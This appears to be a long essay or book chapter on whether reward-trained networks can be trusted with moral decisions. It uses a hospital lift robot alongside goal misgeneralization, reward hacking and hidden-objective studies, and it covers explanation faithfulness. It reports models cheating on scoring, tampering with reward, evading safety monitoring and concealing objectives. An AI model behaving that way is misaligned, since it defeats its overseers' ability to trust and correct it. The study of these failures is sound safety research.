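Premise 3 depends on how often the two rules differ and how many scenes are tested. Suppose that one scene in 1,000 shows an unescorted urgent patient, that the two rules differ only there, and that the robots otherwise never make a mistake. The chance that 500 randomly chosen test scenes include no such patient is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61%. So a robot that follows red jackets will get a perfect score more often than not.

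A perfect score should only slightly reassure a tester who began by thinking the two rules equally likely. The urgent-patient robot is certain to pass all 500 tests, and the red-jacket robot passes them all with probability 0.61, so the chance that the robot follows red jackets falls from 50% to 0.61/(1 + 0.61), or 38%. The tester would need about 3,000 scenes for a 95% chance of including at least one unescorted urgent patient. If one appeared among the 500 and the robot blocked them, the score would still be 99.8%, and many people would blame the failure on a blurred photograph. But a robot that meets 200 people a day at the lifts would come across an unescorted urgent patient about every five days.

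A perfect score on 500 scenes is good evidence that the robot goes wrong in fewer than about 0.6% of scenes like them. The Blog of the APA's *The Ethics of Deep Learning AI and the Epistemic Opacity Dilemma* describes an imagined medical system that routinely saves lives for reasons nobody knows, and asks how much we need to care about not knowing. If failures fell at random, a low failure rate would be a strong reason to care less. But the red-jacket robot fails only with patients who come to the lift alone, and an average over all scenes hides that.

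A tester can also use scenes from outside the source of the training scenes. One staged scene with an unescorted patient separates the top robot in the table from the bottom one almost perfectly, but someone must first think of the jackets as a possible cue. The training scenes with urgent patients also had trolleys in them, and perhaps blankets, drips and people in a hurry. Ten cues that always occur together can be present or absent in 1,024 combinations, but random tests from the same wards will show only the two with all ten cues or none.

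### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave what they describe as the first experimental demonstrations of this problem in reward-trained networks. Their best-known test uses CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a single coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward. A program generates enough levels that an agent can't succeed by memorising a few.

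Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the coin in its usual place and then moved the coin to random positions. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the reward. Running into the obstacles would instead have been a failure of capability.

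Their formal definition has two conditions. The agent must earn little reward in the new setting, and its conduct there must be more probable if it is pursuing some reward than if it is a device with no goal. To infer which reward R the agent appears to pursue from its conduct τ, they use Bayes's rule:

P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) P(R)

On the training levels, the agent's behaviour is equally likely whether it learned "get the coin" or "run to the right". Watching it win any number of those levels therefore doesn't change the odds between the two. In the lift example, the 500 tests shifted the odds a little only because they might have included a few unescorted patients.

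The coin had always stood next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to head for the wall rather than to run right. To test this, the team built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. An agent heading for the wall should have stopped there or come back, but this one kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. Yet the *critic*, a second network trained alongside the policy to estimate future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so the policy and the critic had learned different proxies for the coin.

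Scores on the moved-coin levels can also mislead. When the follow-up paper *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, even though it did not seek the coin out and kept moving right past it. Someone who saw only that score might conclude that the agent was trying to get the coin but was a bit clumsy. The paper's baseline agent got the coin 55.50% of the time, and the paper suggests that the small difference may just reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

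Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues is closer to the red jackets example. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked its way. The reward in training had fitted colour and shape equally well, and the agent went by colour.

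### Would wider training remove the ambiguity?

The obvious reply to premise 1 is to collect a better record, and the experiments support this. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the basic result and spread the training coins over the rightmost fifth of each level. The agent learned to collect coins anywhere, including in the four fifths of the level where it had never seen one, so the training record doesn't have to contain every case.

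Other results are less encouraging. In one maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they instead varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the agent kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised them, because the proxy no longer worked perfectly even in training.

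More variety in training helps only if it is the right kind. The CoinRun agent had already trained on a great many different levels, but they differed in everything except the position of the coin. Another 100,000 photographs of lifts won't help the hospital if every escort in them wears red, though photographs of 2,000 unescorted patients might help a lot. To collect those, someone must first suspect that the jackets matter, and the tester faced the same difficulty. It is less severe in training, because designers can vary many things at once without knowing which of them matter. For example, they could recolour the clothes in every photograph at random.

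Rare cases that occur naturally in training may not be enough. With the rewards used earlier, boarding in front of an urgent patient earns −4 and yielding earns 0.6. A red-jacket robot that meets one unescorted patient in every 1,000 scenes loses an average of 4.6/1,000, or about 0.005 of reward per scene, which is a weak training signal. One in 1,000 is also twenty times rarer than the 2% that helped in CoinRun.

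Another reply is that, although many rules fit the record, training favours simple ones, so a network is unlikely to learn a rule with an exception for leap days. This is a good answer to anyone who claims that a network could have learned absolutely anything. But it shouldn't reassure the hospital, because the rule that is simplest for the network may not be the intended one. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies because proxies are often easier to learn than the intended goal. "Go right" is simpler than "find the coin", and "look for red" is probably simpler than "look for someone who urgently needs treatment". Their agents also behaved consistently when they repeated the training from different random starting points. A bias towards simplicity therefore removes the ambiguity about which rule is learned, but often in favour of the proxy.

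If researchers knew in advance which rules are simple for a given network, they could predict its proxy cues and test for them. Langosco and colleagues list this among the questions for future work.

### When language models learn to cheat

Developers train language models on people's preferences and also reward them on tasks that a program can score, such as writing code. A model sometimes learns to get the score without doing the task. This is *specification gaming*, which many researchers call *reward hacking*. Anthropic describes it as satisfying the letter of the training but not necessarily its spirit.

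How often a model is found reward hacking depends heavily on which tasks the tester uses. In *Recent frontier models are reward hacking*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports results for o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025. METR found reward hacking in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on one set of tasks and in 39 of 128 runs (30.4%) on another. On one task in the second set, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that the difference between the sets may arise because o3 could see the whole scoring function on the second. A developer who had used only the first set would have concluded that o3 hardly ever cheats.

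The reward is at fault here because it reinforces cheating. But we still don't know what the model learned, because several rules could also explain the cheating. The model might have learned to exploit weak scoring programs when it writes code, to do whatever earns the reward, or to act like the sort of character who cheats. These rules lead to the same behaviour on the training tasks but very different behaviour elsewhere.

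Some results suggest that models learn the bad character. The forum post *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* describes a 2025 study in which Taylor and colleagues trained models on examples of reward hacking in harmless tasks such as poetry and simple coding. The models then misbehaved in unrelated areas, for instance by writing fantasies about setting up dictatorships. The post also mentions an Anthropic study in which changing what the model was told about the bad training data could stop this kind of spread. If so, what a model learns from cheating depends partly on how the cheating was presented to it.

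*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a change that an ordinary test missed. Its researchers trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on examples of reward hacking and compared it with a version trained without them. Both versions scored 0% on the paper's main test for misaligned behaviour. But the researchers also examined the models' activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input. On the same test questions, a pattern they had labelled a "toxic persona" was noticeably more active in the model trained to cheat. Greater activity in this pattern is not itself misconduct, and the label is the researchers' own. They also tested for deception on three other sets of questions, and they conclude that reward hacking causes some misaligned behaviour.

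The most recent result points to a different rule. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes a large model, "Hacker-Opus", trained on 80 environments from real model development that the researchers knew were hackable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. But the researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or pursue reward beyond the current task. They conclude that it seeks reward within each task and is willing to do harm to get it, but otherwise remains aligned.

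That rule is much narrower than "be bad", though hardly reassuring. It is also hard to reconcile with the dictatorship fantasies, and the two studies differ in too many ways to say why. They used different models, and one trained on examples of harmless cheating while the other used reward training on production tasks. Nobody could have inferred the difference in results from the fact that both models had learned to cheat.

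### Looking for an objective that someone has planted

With Hacker-Opus, researchers had to guess what the model had learned and then see whether the guess fitted. They can't check such a guess against the right answer, because nobody knows it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) avoids this problem. One group of researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, and other teams tried to find the objective without being told what it was.

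The planted objective was to get high scores from reward networks, including by exploiting their errors. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, chrisg777's reading notes on the study, describes how the researchers trained the model. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 features that reward networks supposedly score too highly, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. Further training penalised the model for admitting what it was doing.

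The researchers left five of the bad habits out of training, which let them test what the model had learned. A model that had learned only the other 47 would have no reason to show these five, whereas a model whose objective was to score well with reward networks would show them too. The model did show them, which favours the second explanation.

Asking the model directly was unlikely to work because training had penalised honest answers. Anthropic compares the general problem to *King Lear*, in which the king tests how much his daughters love him and two of them, knowing it is a test, tell him what he wants to hear. The lift robot does not pose this problem because it cannot detect when it is being tested. A language model may be able to, and then even a well-chosen test case may not show how it behaves at other times.

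Three of the four auditing teams found the hidden objective. They had access to the model's weights and training data, which they used along with conversations designed to draw the behaviour out. The fourth team could only talk to the model, so it had only behaviour to go on, and it failed. One game with four teams can't establish how much each kind of access helps, and an objective that researchers trained in on purpose may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

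## Whether a moral decision-maker must have knowable reasons

Many people would object to the hospital's lift robot if nobody could say why it yields to some people and not to others, even if the hospital could show that the robot almost never keeps an urgent patient waiting. They argue that a decision with moral weight must be justifiable to the people it affects, which means giving the reasons behind it, and that nobody can read those reasons directly from a reward-trained network. They conclude that no hospital, bank or court should trust such a network with moral decisions unless something else supplies the reasons.

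The phrase "the reasons behind it" can mean the reasons that justify a decision or the reasons that produced it. If the robot yields to a man having a heart attack, the hospital can justify this by pointing to the heart attack, even if the robot responded to a red jacket. The argument depends on the stronger claim that people are entitled to know the reasons that produced the decision. This claim is attractive when a judge takes a bribe and then gives the verdict that the law required anyway. The losing side can't fault the verdict, but it has a serious complaint about how the judge reached it, and the next litigant has good grounds to expect a bad verdict. A network takes no bribes, so the concern that applies to machines is mainly that the next decision may be bad.

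In *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, Alaieri and Vellino argue that people can trust an autonomous robot only if they know which ethical principles it applies and it applies them in a deterministic and predictable way. They imagine a robot that finds the best action in a complicated moral dilemma. A person who can't follow its calculation might wrongly conclude that it acted unethically, and without a coherent explanation would have no grounds for trusting it. Their real example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its developers found it hard to explain why it had made its mistakes or how it had come up with its brilliant moves.

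Determinism seems the wrong requirement. A trained network with fixed weights always computes the same output for the same photograph, so it can be deterministic and still unreadable. Written principles don't guarantee predictability, since a robot with the rule "yield to urgent patients" is only as predictable as its ability to detect urgency. Alaieri and Vellino ultimately favour a hybrid design, in which fixed rules prevent catastrophic actions and the robot learns the rest from experience. The rules would explain why the robot refused certain actions, but not how it chose among the ones they allow.

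Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, make the argument with a more everyday example, in which a bank uses a learning algorithm to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that the algorithm never receives an applicant's race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and when given ten applications that human judges consider equally good, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. Finding out why may be nearly impossible if the algorithm is a complicated neural network, but if it is a decision tree, which is a chain of questions that people can read, an auditor may discover that it uses the addresses of applicants who were born or used to live in poor areas.

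The ten applications show that the algorithm discriminates, without anyone inspecting its workings. They don't show how it uses the addresses, which the bank needs to know to correct the fault and the applicant needs to know to dispute the decision.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that, in general, an algorithm that takes over a social role from people inherits the requirements that applied to those people. These include transparency and predictability. Judges, for example, follow precedent partly so that citizens can predict rulings and plan around them. But if a machine's obligations come from the human role it fills, critics can fairly ask how well humans meet them.

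### Holding machines to the human standard

In *Towards Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-Up Learning Frameworks*, Shaw, Stöckel and colleagues start from the AI researcher Francesca Rossi's question of whether anyone can prove that a system based on statistical learning will do nothing morally wrong. They answer that nobody should demand such proof, because no human could meet the demand. They argue that a machine should do at least as well as people, but need not justify how it came by its principles. Those principles should be open to change, consistent with one another, applicable to every member of the society, and as few as possible.

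Shaw and colleagues do offer a partial guarantee from learning theory. Let |H| be the number of different policies that a network could learn, and suppose that the right one is among them. A network that fits m randomly drawn examples will then have an error rate below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

m ≥ (ln|H| − ln δ)/ε.

If each weight can take 256 values, ln|H| is about 5.5 times the number of weights. Guarini's network has about 800 weights, so it would need about 444,000 labelled cases for a 95% chance of an error rate below 1%. He trained it on 59. A lift robot with a million weights would need more than 550 million scenes for the same guarantee. Shaw and colleagues note that far fewer examples may be enough in practice. But the guarantee covers only the average error, which is already low for the red-jacket robot.

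Their main proposal is a group of agents that learn from one another as well as from people. If xᵢ stands for the moral principles of agent i, expressed as numbers, each agent changes its principles according to

dxᵢ/dt = −Σ αᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ),

where αᵢⱼ is the trust that agent i places in agent j. In other words, every agent drifts towards the others, and fastest towards those it trusts most. Take two lift robots, one of which yields when the chance of urgency exceeds 8% and the other when it exceeds 16%. If each moves a quarter of the way towards the other, their thresholds become 10% and 14%, and with repetition both approach 12%.

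Trust changes as the agents observe one another. Suppose a robot starts with a 50% probability that its neighbour shares its principles. It expects a like-minded robot to yield to a certain patient 98% of the time, and any other robot to yield half the time. If the neighbour boards the lift instead, then by Bayes's rule the probability that it is like-minded falls to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.5), or about 4%, and the first robot will then learn very little from it. This allows groups with different morals to settle on separate standards instead of an average that suits neither.

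Agents that learned from the same flawed examples will agree whether or not they are right. Red-jacket robots on the same ward would agree from the start, and if a better robot joined them and yielded to an unescorted patient, they would trust it less. People are part of the group too, and their conduct could correct the robots, but only if the robots saw them make way for unescorted patients.

Shaw and colleagues also suggest extracting logical statements from the network and checking them for contradictions. But the rule "yield to red jackets" would pass this check, and it is also very simple and applies to everyone. They had not yet built the group of agents or the consistency checker, and they list both as next steps.

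Holding machines to the human standard also leaves much of the demand for reasons in place. People don't expect a nurse to prove that she will never do wrong, but they will ask her why if she keeps a patient out of a lift.

### How well people know their own reasons

If the nurse's answer is false, it doesn't reveal why she acted. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and three colleagues argue that people's explanations of their own decisions are much less reliable than critics of AI assume. People can always give reasons, but those reasons may not describe the process that led to the decision. If this is right, critics who reject networks for being opaque are applying a double standard.

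The classic evidence on how accurately people explain their own choices comes from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's "Telling more than we can know" (1977), as *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* notes. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. However, because the stockings didn't differ, the shoppers had no good reason to give. The study shows that people will supply a reason when they have none, which is weaker than showing that they misreport the reasons they do have.

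In split-brain patients, surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy, so researchers could show a picture to one half alone. In one test, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to the half of a patient's brain that controlled speech and a snowy scene to the other half. The patient then picked out related pictures, a chicken with one hand and a shovel with the other. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The speaking half of his brain had no information about the snow. Gazzaniga attributed such stories to an "interpreter" in that half, which he said makes sense of whatever the person has just done. The test does not show whether an intact brain works the same way.

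Experiments on *choice blindness* address that question with healthy people. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes the original design, which Johansson and colleagues published in 2005. Participants saw two photographs of faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen, or sometimes secretly the other one, and asked them to explain their choice. Participants could be led to explain why they had chosen a face that they had rejected.

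*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) extended this to moral attitudes. Participants completed a paper survey about general moral principles and dilemmas then in the news. A magic trick built into the survey reversed two of each participant's answers, so that someone who had agreed with a statement now appeared to have agreed with its opposite. Most of the reversals went unnoticed, and 69% of participants missed at least one. This means that more participants missed both than the 31% who noticed both. Participants often gave coherent and unequivocal arguments for the opposite of what they had said moments earlier.

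Participants who argued for a view they had never expressed can't have been reporting why they expressed it. At least some participants must therefore have composed their reasons on the spot, and their explanations gave no obvious sign of this. That is a serious problem for anyone who treats stated reasons as a record of what produced a decision. But the experiment doesn't show that people's reasons are false when nobody has tampered with their answers. Filling in a survey also takes less thought than many decisions that people have to defend.

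Zerilli and colleagues cite a review which found that prejudicial publicity affects professional judges and lay jurors similarly, despite their best efforts to be impartial. A decision-maker's colleagues may not always catch a bad reason either. In a 1978 study that Zerilli and colleagues also cite, people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if the person gave a reason, even an empty one like having to make copies.

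### The case for asking more of machines

Even if people and networks are equally opaque, people affected by a network's decisions may still be owed an explanation. Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions, but dispute what kind it should be. Someone who asks why Mary stayed at home on a Saturday night wants to hear that she is saving for a house, not a description of her neurons. Explanations of a machine's decisions should likewise give the factors that mattered. For example, a motor insurer could tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if she had done 10% or less of her driving at night.

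An insurer can test whether night driving affects its network's output by changing that input and seeing whether the output changes, which challenges the claim that a network can't supply reasons. But the insurer's inputs have names that the driver understands. The lift robot's inputs are pixels, and telling a patient that the robot would have yielded if a particular pixel had been redder would explain little.

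Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people ask more of machines because they wrongly believe they understand how other people make decisions. This fits the double-standard diagnosis, but it doesn't settle whether the stricter standard is right, since people could be right to ask more of machines even if their reason for doing so is bad.

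Some philosophers defend the stricter standard by pointing to the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. Software in the Boeing 737 Max 8 relied heavily on one sensor for the aircraft's angle, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the software pushed the nose down. Explaining this by saying that the system "believed" the aircraft was climbing does little to help prevent another crash. Engineers need to know that the design depended on a single sensor. They can discover such a flaw in a machine and redesign it, whereas nobody can yet trace a person's beliefs to the wiring of their brain. Designers therefore have more responsibility for what a machine does than anyone has for another adult's decisions.

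The example is less helpful for networks that learn. Engineers could find the fault in the aircraft because a person had designed the system to work that way. The lift robot is just as open to inspection, but its million weights don't reveal whether it responds to the patient or the jacket. The same philosophers acknowledge this kind of difficulty. A network that recognises dogs, they suggest, might rely on a quantity such as

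x₁⁷ · x₄ · ∛x₅ / x₂³,

where each x is the colour of a pixel. No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to this formula, and if someone offered an approximation in everyday words, nobody could verify that it captured the formula's meaning. They conclude that for such networks we have to fall back on technical explanations. But a technical explanation of this sort would give a patient nothing to dispute. It seems to be a better argument for keeping such networks away from patients than for publishing their formulas.

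It is easier to find out what a machine responds to than what a person does. Engineers can show a robot the same photograph again with only the jackets recoloured, whereas a porter sent back to the lift would remember the first occasion. It is therefore reasonable to expect a machine's owners to run such tests.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, doesn't dispute that machines can be as transparent as people, but he still defends holding them to a stricter standard. He argues that the hidden part of human decision-making is stable, much the same in everyone, and comparatively safe. Some writers fear that a machine could find a strange way of following its instructions and turn the universe into paper clips, which no human decision-maker will do. Hill also argues that people will go on being racist in predictable ways, while opaque machines may create new forms of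 racism and new ways to hide it. Plausible explanations could then do harm by disguising what would otherwise alarm people.

Hill's defence is stronger than the one based on the aircraft because it applies directly to the lift. A porter may be unable to say how he recognises an urgent patient, but hospitals know the ways porters go wrong, such as getting tired or favouring people they like. No porter would ignore a man gasping for breath just because nobody near him was wearing red.

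The stricter standard is therefore provisional. A robot that hospitals had used for twenty years with the same weights might be more predictable than the hospitals' human porters. Hill accepts that if there were only one kind of opaque AI, and it changed as slowly as people do and we had observed it for as long, there might be no relevant difference between it and people. Zerilli and colleagues think the standard should depend on what is at stake, not on who or what decides. The two views are closer than they look, because an unfamiliar way of going wrong can raise the stakes.

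### If no short rule captures morality

Both sides of the double-standard dispute expect useful reasons to be brief, but moral particularists doubt that a brief statement of reasons can be complete. Jonathan Dancy, the particularist whose suggestion about neural networks Guarini tested, argues that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it, or not count at all, in another. The fact that I borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to return it to you, but not if you stole it from a library. We could add this exception to a rule about returning borrowed books, but a particularist will expect to find more exceptions however many we add.

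Kuipers (2018), in *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, reaches a related view from robotics. He pictures moral categories as regions in a space with a huge number of dimensions, one for each way situations can differ. Simple abstractions only weakly approximate these regions. Rules are clear and easy to explain, but in practice they always have exceptions. Kuipers therefore thinks robots, like children, can acquire adequate moral criteria only by learning, which favours systems whose reasons are hard to state.

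A short explanation of a decision can leave out features that matter. If ten yes-or-no features of a scene could matter, there are 1,024 possible scenes. The explanation "the robot yielded because she was bleeding and alone" fixes two features, so it fits 256 scenes equally well. If yielding is right in 250 of them, anyone who treats the explanation as a rule will be wrong in the other six, and the explanation doesn't identify which six.

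This need not defeat the demand for reasons. A particularist can still say why an act was right on a given occasion, and people seldom want more than that. As Zerilli and colleagues observe, we usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and expect to hear only the significant factors. "She was bleeding" can be a true explanation even though it omits the fact that no fire alarm was ringing. But we can't use it to predict how the robot will act when an alarm is ringing. Particularism is therefore more of a problem for Alaieri and Vellino, who want known principles to be applied predictably, than for a patient who wants to know why she had to wait.

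Particularism may also be a poor description of what networks learn. In Guarini's network, killing always counted against an act. If every network were like this, a short list of considerations and their weights would explain a great deal. But his network judged cases that people had already put into words, and networks given other kinds of input may differ.

### Matching the demand to the machine

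In *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*, Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023) argue that different agents need different amounts of explanation. They rank four levels of interpretability by how difficult they are to build. The lowest is a black box with no explanation, and the second is a black box whose decisions another model explains afterwards. The third is "algorithmic transparency", which they propose to understand as logical rules or probabilistic limits on what the agent does. The highest is "decomposability", an intuitive, step-by-step explanation of each major decision.

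The more power an agent has to affect the world, the more transparent it needs to be. Vijayaraghavan and Badea give the example of a program that shows its user positive news stories first. If someone writes it for personal use, it probably needs no transparency. If it becomes a commercial product, it needs more, because it may help to create echo chambers and polarise a population.

| Type of agent | Minimum level |
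|---|---|
| Black box that people are to trust | Explanations or sequences of decisions that are consistent across important subgroups |
| Agent with a single purpose | Guarantees about its behaviour |
| General-purpose agent | Guarantees, plus explanations produced while it works |
| Many agents acting together | Guarantees for each agent, combined into guarantees for the group |
| Agent with several kinds of user | Guarantees, plus explanations that suit each kind of user |

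Tying the requirement to the agent's reach is sensible, and it avoids having to trust either every network or none. The ranking is less satisfactory for the people affected, because how hard something is to build is a poor measure of how much it tells them. A guarantee that the robot yields to 99% of urgent patients ranks above an explanation given afterwards, but it gives a patient in the other 1% no reason for the robot's decision. Vijayaraghavan and Badea describe their proposals as general safety rules based on limited evidence. They also warn that explanations oversimplify, because ideas such as trust and morality lose some of their meaning when people turn them into data.

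They go further and advise against using agents trained purely from the bottom up, since such agents are more likely to learn improper principles that show up in new environments. They prefer top-down or hybrid agents, with the moral objective kept as separate as possible from the task objective, as it was in the Pac-Man experiment. On this advice, the hospital shouldn't use its lift robot at all, even if the robot can explain its decisions well.

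General-purpose language models need the highest level of interpretability on this scheme, and they are among the hardest systems to make that interpretable. In 2023, Vijayaraghavan and Badea noted that mathematical work on how networks process information was limited to toy models. Researchers have since studied activations in full-sized models, including the "toxic persona" pattern in GPT-4o, but finding such a pattern is far from explaining each decision step by step.

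For an ordinary black box, the minimum is much easier to check. The hospital would compare the robot's explanations across subgroups of patients, such as the old and the young. It would have to think to include unescorted patients as a subgroup, which is the same difficulty that testers face. A robot that attributed every decision to the patient's condition would give consistent explanations across all the subgroups, even if it had been responding to the jackets.

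## What makes an explanation faithful

Consistent explanations can still be false. To judge the lift robot's explanations, the hospital has to distinguish several ways an explanation can be good.

Suppose the robot has a *captioning network*, a second neural network that produces a sentence about each decision. A man on a trolley arrives at the lift with two porters in red jackets, the robot yields, and the captioning network produces "I yielded because a patient is on a trolley." This explanation is *grounded*, because the features it names are present in the photograph. It is also *plausible*, because people find it convincing. But it is *faithful* only if it names the cues that made the robot yield. If the robot responds only to red jackets, the explanation is unfaithful, because the patient on the trolley did not affect the decision.

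Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that someone will reoffend, along with an explanation the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge has no reason to doubt it.

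An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. In Boston University's *Making Artificial Intelligence Intelligible*, the computer scientist Kate Saenko imagines a network that has learned to answer "woman" whenever a picture shows a kitchen, because most kitchens in its training pictures had a woman in them. An explanation that cited the kitchen would be correct, but people would call it terrible. Nurses would probably react the same way to "I yielded because of the red jackets". If the hospital trained the captioning network on nurses' ratings, the network could learn not to give the only true explanation.

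An explanation can also be *useful*, meaning that it helps someone do a task better, without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers that come with highlighted words, so they do better, even though the highlights don't show how the system reached its answers. A printout of every multiplication in the lift robot's network would be completely accurate, but it wouldn't help a patient.

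### Where the sentence comes from

A *justification*, which some papers call a rationalization, explains why a decision fits the visible evidence, however the decision was made. A captioning network that receives only the photograph and the robot's choice can only produce justifications. It might learn from sentences in which nurses explained why a robot should yield. Jacovi and Goldberg use a text generator trained on such explanations as their example of a design that favours plausibility without guaranteeing faithfulness. The captioning network's sentences may still be true, but only if the robot happens to respond to the cues the nurses mentioned.

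An *introspective explanation* is built from the decision network's internal state and is meant to report what produced the decision. For the lift robot, the captioning network would take in the decision network's activations. It would then have better evidence, but might not use it well. A red-jacket robot's activations may well contain traces of the trolley, which the decision network detected but did not use. The captioning network could pick up those traces and cite the trolley as the reason.

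Calling an explanation "introspective" therefore describes how it was built and what it is for, but its faithfulness still needs testing. Jacovi and Goldberg give the same warning about models that their designers call inherently interpretable. For example, many language networks contain an attention mechanism, which gives some words more weight than others. Some researchers treated those weights as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on their faithfulness.

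Human ratings of explanations can't replace testing. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the network well enough to judge whether an explanation was faithful wouldn't need the explanation. They also object to scoring explanations against the correct answers, because a faithful explanation of a mistake should show what caused the mistake.

### Faithfulness comes in degrees

No short explanation captures everything a large network does, so any such explanation will fail to match the network's behaviour on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that researchers kept finding such inputs and declaring one method after another unfaithful. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular range of inputs.

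The two-input robot with the conspicuous jackets shows why this makes sense. Removing the jackets cuts its chance of yielding from 98% to 8%, while removing the patient cuts it only to 92%. Saying that it yielded because of the jackets is therefore slightly incomplete, while saying that it yielded because of the patient is almost entirely wrong.

When a patient arrives alone, however, the robot yields 8% of the time, compared with 2% when the picture shows neither cue. If it yields, the patient is the only cue that can have contributed to the decision. So a sentence that explains the decision poorly in one kind of scene can be the best explanation available in another.

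### Changing the cue

The most direct way to test an explanation is to change the input. A tester records the robot's decision on a photograph, edits out only one cue and runs the robot again on the edited photograph. If the decision changes, it depended on that cue, and an explanation that doesn't mention the cue is incomplete.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) applied this test to a language model that misdescribed the output of some code in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed two values from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently misled it.

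Suppose the hospital collects 200 images of urgent patients with red-jacketed escorts, and the robot yields in all of them. When a technician edits out the jackets, the robot changes its decision in 150 of them. On the original images, the captioning network, which names one cue per image, named the jackets in 4 cases, the patient in 190 and something else in 6.

The explanations left out the jackets in at least 146 (97%) of the 150 images where the jackets mattered, since only 4 explanations mentioned them at all. At least 140 of the 150 named the patient instead, since at most 50 of the 190 explanations that named the patient can belong to the remaining images. Chance can't account for the 150 changed decisions, because a robot that yields with a probability of 98% would change its decision in only about 4 of the 200 images if it saw the same photographs again.

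The patient may still have made a difference in those 140 cases. The robot might yield only when it sees both a patient and red jackets, in which case an explanation that names only the patient would be incomplete but not false. To find out, the technician has to edit out the patient and leave the jackets. If the robot still yields, the explanation was wrong.

We also can't conclude that the explanations for the other 50 images were faithful. Either cue may have been enough by itself in those scenes, so that the patient alone led to the same decision after the jackets were removed. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a similar case in lending. If a credit model applies a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place. A test that changes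 one factor at a time will therefore find that neither matters.

The editing itself may also have caused some of the 150 changes. An image with smudged or missing clothing may be unlike any image the robot was trained on. The technician should therefore make equally large edits to a blank stretch of wall. If those changed 60 decisions, the evidence that the jackets influenced the robot's decisions would be much weaker.

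### Predicting other decisions

If an explanation reveals how a network decides, a reader should be able to use it to predict what the network will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this idea into a test. A reader, which in their study is another language model, sees an input, the tested model's decision and a second, similar input. It predicts the decision on the second input, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

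gain = (A_with − A_without)/(1 − A_without),

where A is the reader's accuracy. If a reader is right 80% of the time without explanations and 85% with them, the gain is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. A negative gain means that the explanations mislead. For 18 language models explaining their own decisions, Mayne and colleagues found gains of between 11% and 37%.

An explanation's score depends heavily on the scenes used to test it. In ordinary hospital scenes, patients on trolleys and red jackets appear together. If a robot actually yields to red jackets, a reader who believes that it yields to patients will still predict its behaviour almost perfectly, so the false explanation can get a high score. If the new scenes instead show unescorted patients, and porters in red jackets without a patient, the same reader will be wrong nearly every time.

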